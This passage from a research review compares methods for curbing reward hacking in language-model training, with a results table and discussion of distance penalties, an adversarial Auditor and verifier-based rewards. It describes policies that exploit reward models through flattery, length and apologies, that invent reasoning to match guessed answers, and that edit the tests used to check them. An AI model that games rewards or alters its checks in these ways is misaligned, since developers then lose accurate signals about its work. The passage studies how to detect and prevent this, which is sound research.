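| None (starting policy) | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% |
| Adversarially trained reward model | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% |
| InfoRM without the distance penalty | 43.7% | 65.2 | 206 | 36.1% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% |
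| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% |

Every method reduced hacking, but all except the Auditor lost at least six points of helpfulness compared with PPO. Retraining the reward model on the same hacks helped less than keeping the Auditor active during training. The comparison leaves out Dai and colleagues' method and InfoRM's distance penalty, so it doesn't establish that auditing is better than the best distance penalties.

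An Auditor also detects mostly the kinds of hack it was trained on. When trained on sycophancy and tested on excess length, or the reverse, it had an AUROC of 75% to 77%. When either the training or the test task was coding, the AUROC was only 55% to 62%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Other researchers examine a reward model's features without training an opponent. *IR$^3$* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to split a reward into contributions from features that a person can inspect. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses the same tool to find features that make preferences unstable, but leaves monitoring those features during policy training to future work.

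### Good answers far away and hacks close by

All the distance penalties assume that unfamiliar answers are more likely to be overrated than to be excellent. In the opening example, the first answer might be an elegant solution unlike anything in the developer's comparisons, and the penalty would then reject the best answer. Beigi and colleagues found that raising γ improved both safety and usefulness up to a value of 2 or 3, depending on the task. Higher values reduced hacking further, but the policy also lost good answers.

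Only new judgements can establish whether an unfamiliar answer is good. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of pausing to collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model. If the constants in their formula stay the same, splitting training into k equal rounds raises the final gold score by β × d × log k. With β = 0.2 and d = 3, four rounds add 0.83. Retraining extends the range in which the reward model is reliable, whereas a penalty keeps the policy inside the old range. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a method that adapts the reward model to the policy's internal features as they change, without pauses.

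Some hacks lie close to the data distribution. The same paper describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses with apologies. Apologies are common in preference data, so a response full of them may contain no unsupported token. If the first answer in the opening example were merely flattering and lay at a distance of 0.5, its reward after the penalty would be 2.9, and it would win by a wide margin.

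Disagreement between reward models fails here for a related reason. If annotators tended to reward flattery, every model trained on their choices will probably reward it too. Beigi and colleagues offer this explanation for the adversarially trained reward model's weaker results on sycophancy and gaming. The Auditor did better because it examines how an answer earned its reward instead of how unusual the answer is. But its examples of good answers also come from the preference data, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss hacks caused by faults in those data. A better density model wouldn't help, since it would learn that flattering answers are normal.

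### When the prompts change too

Dai and colleagues point out that a prompt unlike any in the preference data may have no supported response. Every answer then gets the same low value, so the penalty can't guide the policy. A detector for incoming prompts gains a use when the prompts don't stay fixed, because the developer can leave flagged prompts out of policy training until people have compared some answers to them.

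A model of p(x) could also set the strength of a distance penalty on responses. Unlike adding a prompt-only term to the reward, multiplying the distance by a number that depends on the prompt can change which answer scores highest. In the opening example, with a penalty of 0.1 per unit, the first answer scores highest at 2.4, against 2.3 for the second. With a penalty of 1 per unit, the third scores highest at 1.5, against 1.4 for the second and −3 for the first. A developer could use the small penalty on common prompts, where the reward model has seen many comparisons, and the large one on rare prompts. None of the experiments above tested such a rule, and it would still need a model of the responses to calculate the distances.

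The mix of prompts also affects how much hacking there is to prevent. In most of the InfoRM experiments, half of the training prompts were requests for help and half were attempts to provoke harmful answers, which led to more hacking. With this mix, adding the distance penalty beat InfoRM alone by 15 to 26 points on harmful requests, depending on the language model. With two requests for help for every harmful one, the lead was 9 points. A penalty tuned on one mix may therefore be too weak or needlessly strong on another.

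### Rewards from tests and proof checkers

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the learned reward model with a program that checks the answer. Such a program doesn't extrapolate from preference data. A test's result doesn't depend on how familiar the code is, and a sound proof checker rejects an invalid proof however unusual it is. Penalizing answers for differing from earlier ones would therefore mainly discourage new solutions.

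These rewards fail when passing the check is easier than doing the task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a policy can guess it and invent the reasoning. If the policy can edit files or use tools, it may change the tests. With a proof checker, the formal statement may also differ from what the developer meant, so a valid proof settles the wrong question. Modelling p(x) or p(y given x) corrects none of these faults, because the error is in what the program checks.

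Giving partial credit doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compares rewarding a policy only when it passes every test with rewarding it in proportion to the number of tests it passes. Suppose one of eight attempts hacks the tests and scores 1. Its score is 0.88 above the group's average if the other seven score 0, but only 0.44 above if partial credit gives them 0.5 each, so training reinforces the hack less. In the experiments, hacking spread slightly later with partial credit, but the delay was not statistically significant, and the policies hacked about equally often by the end of training.
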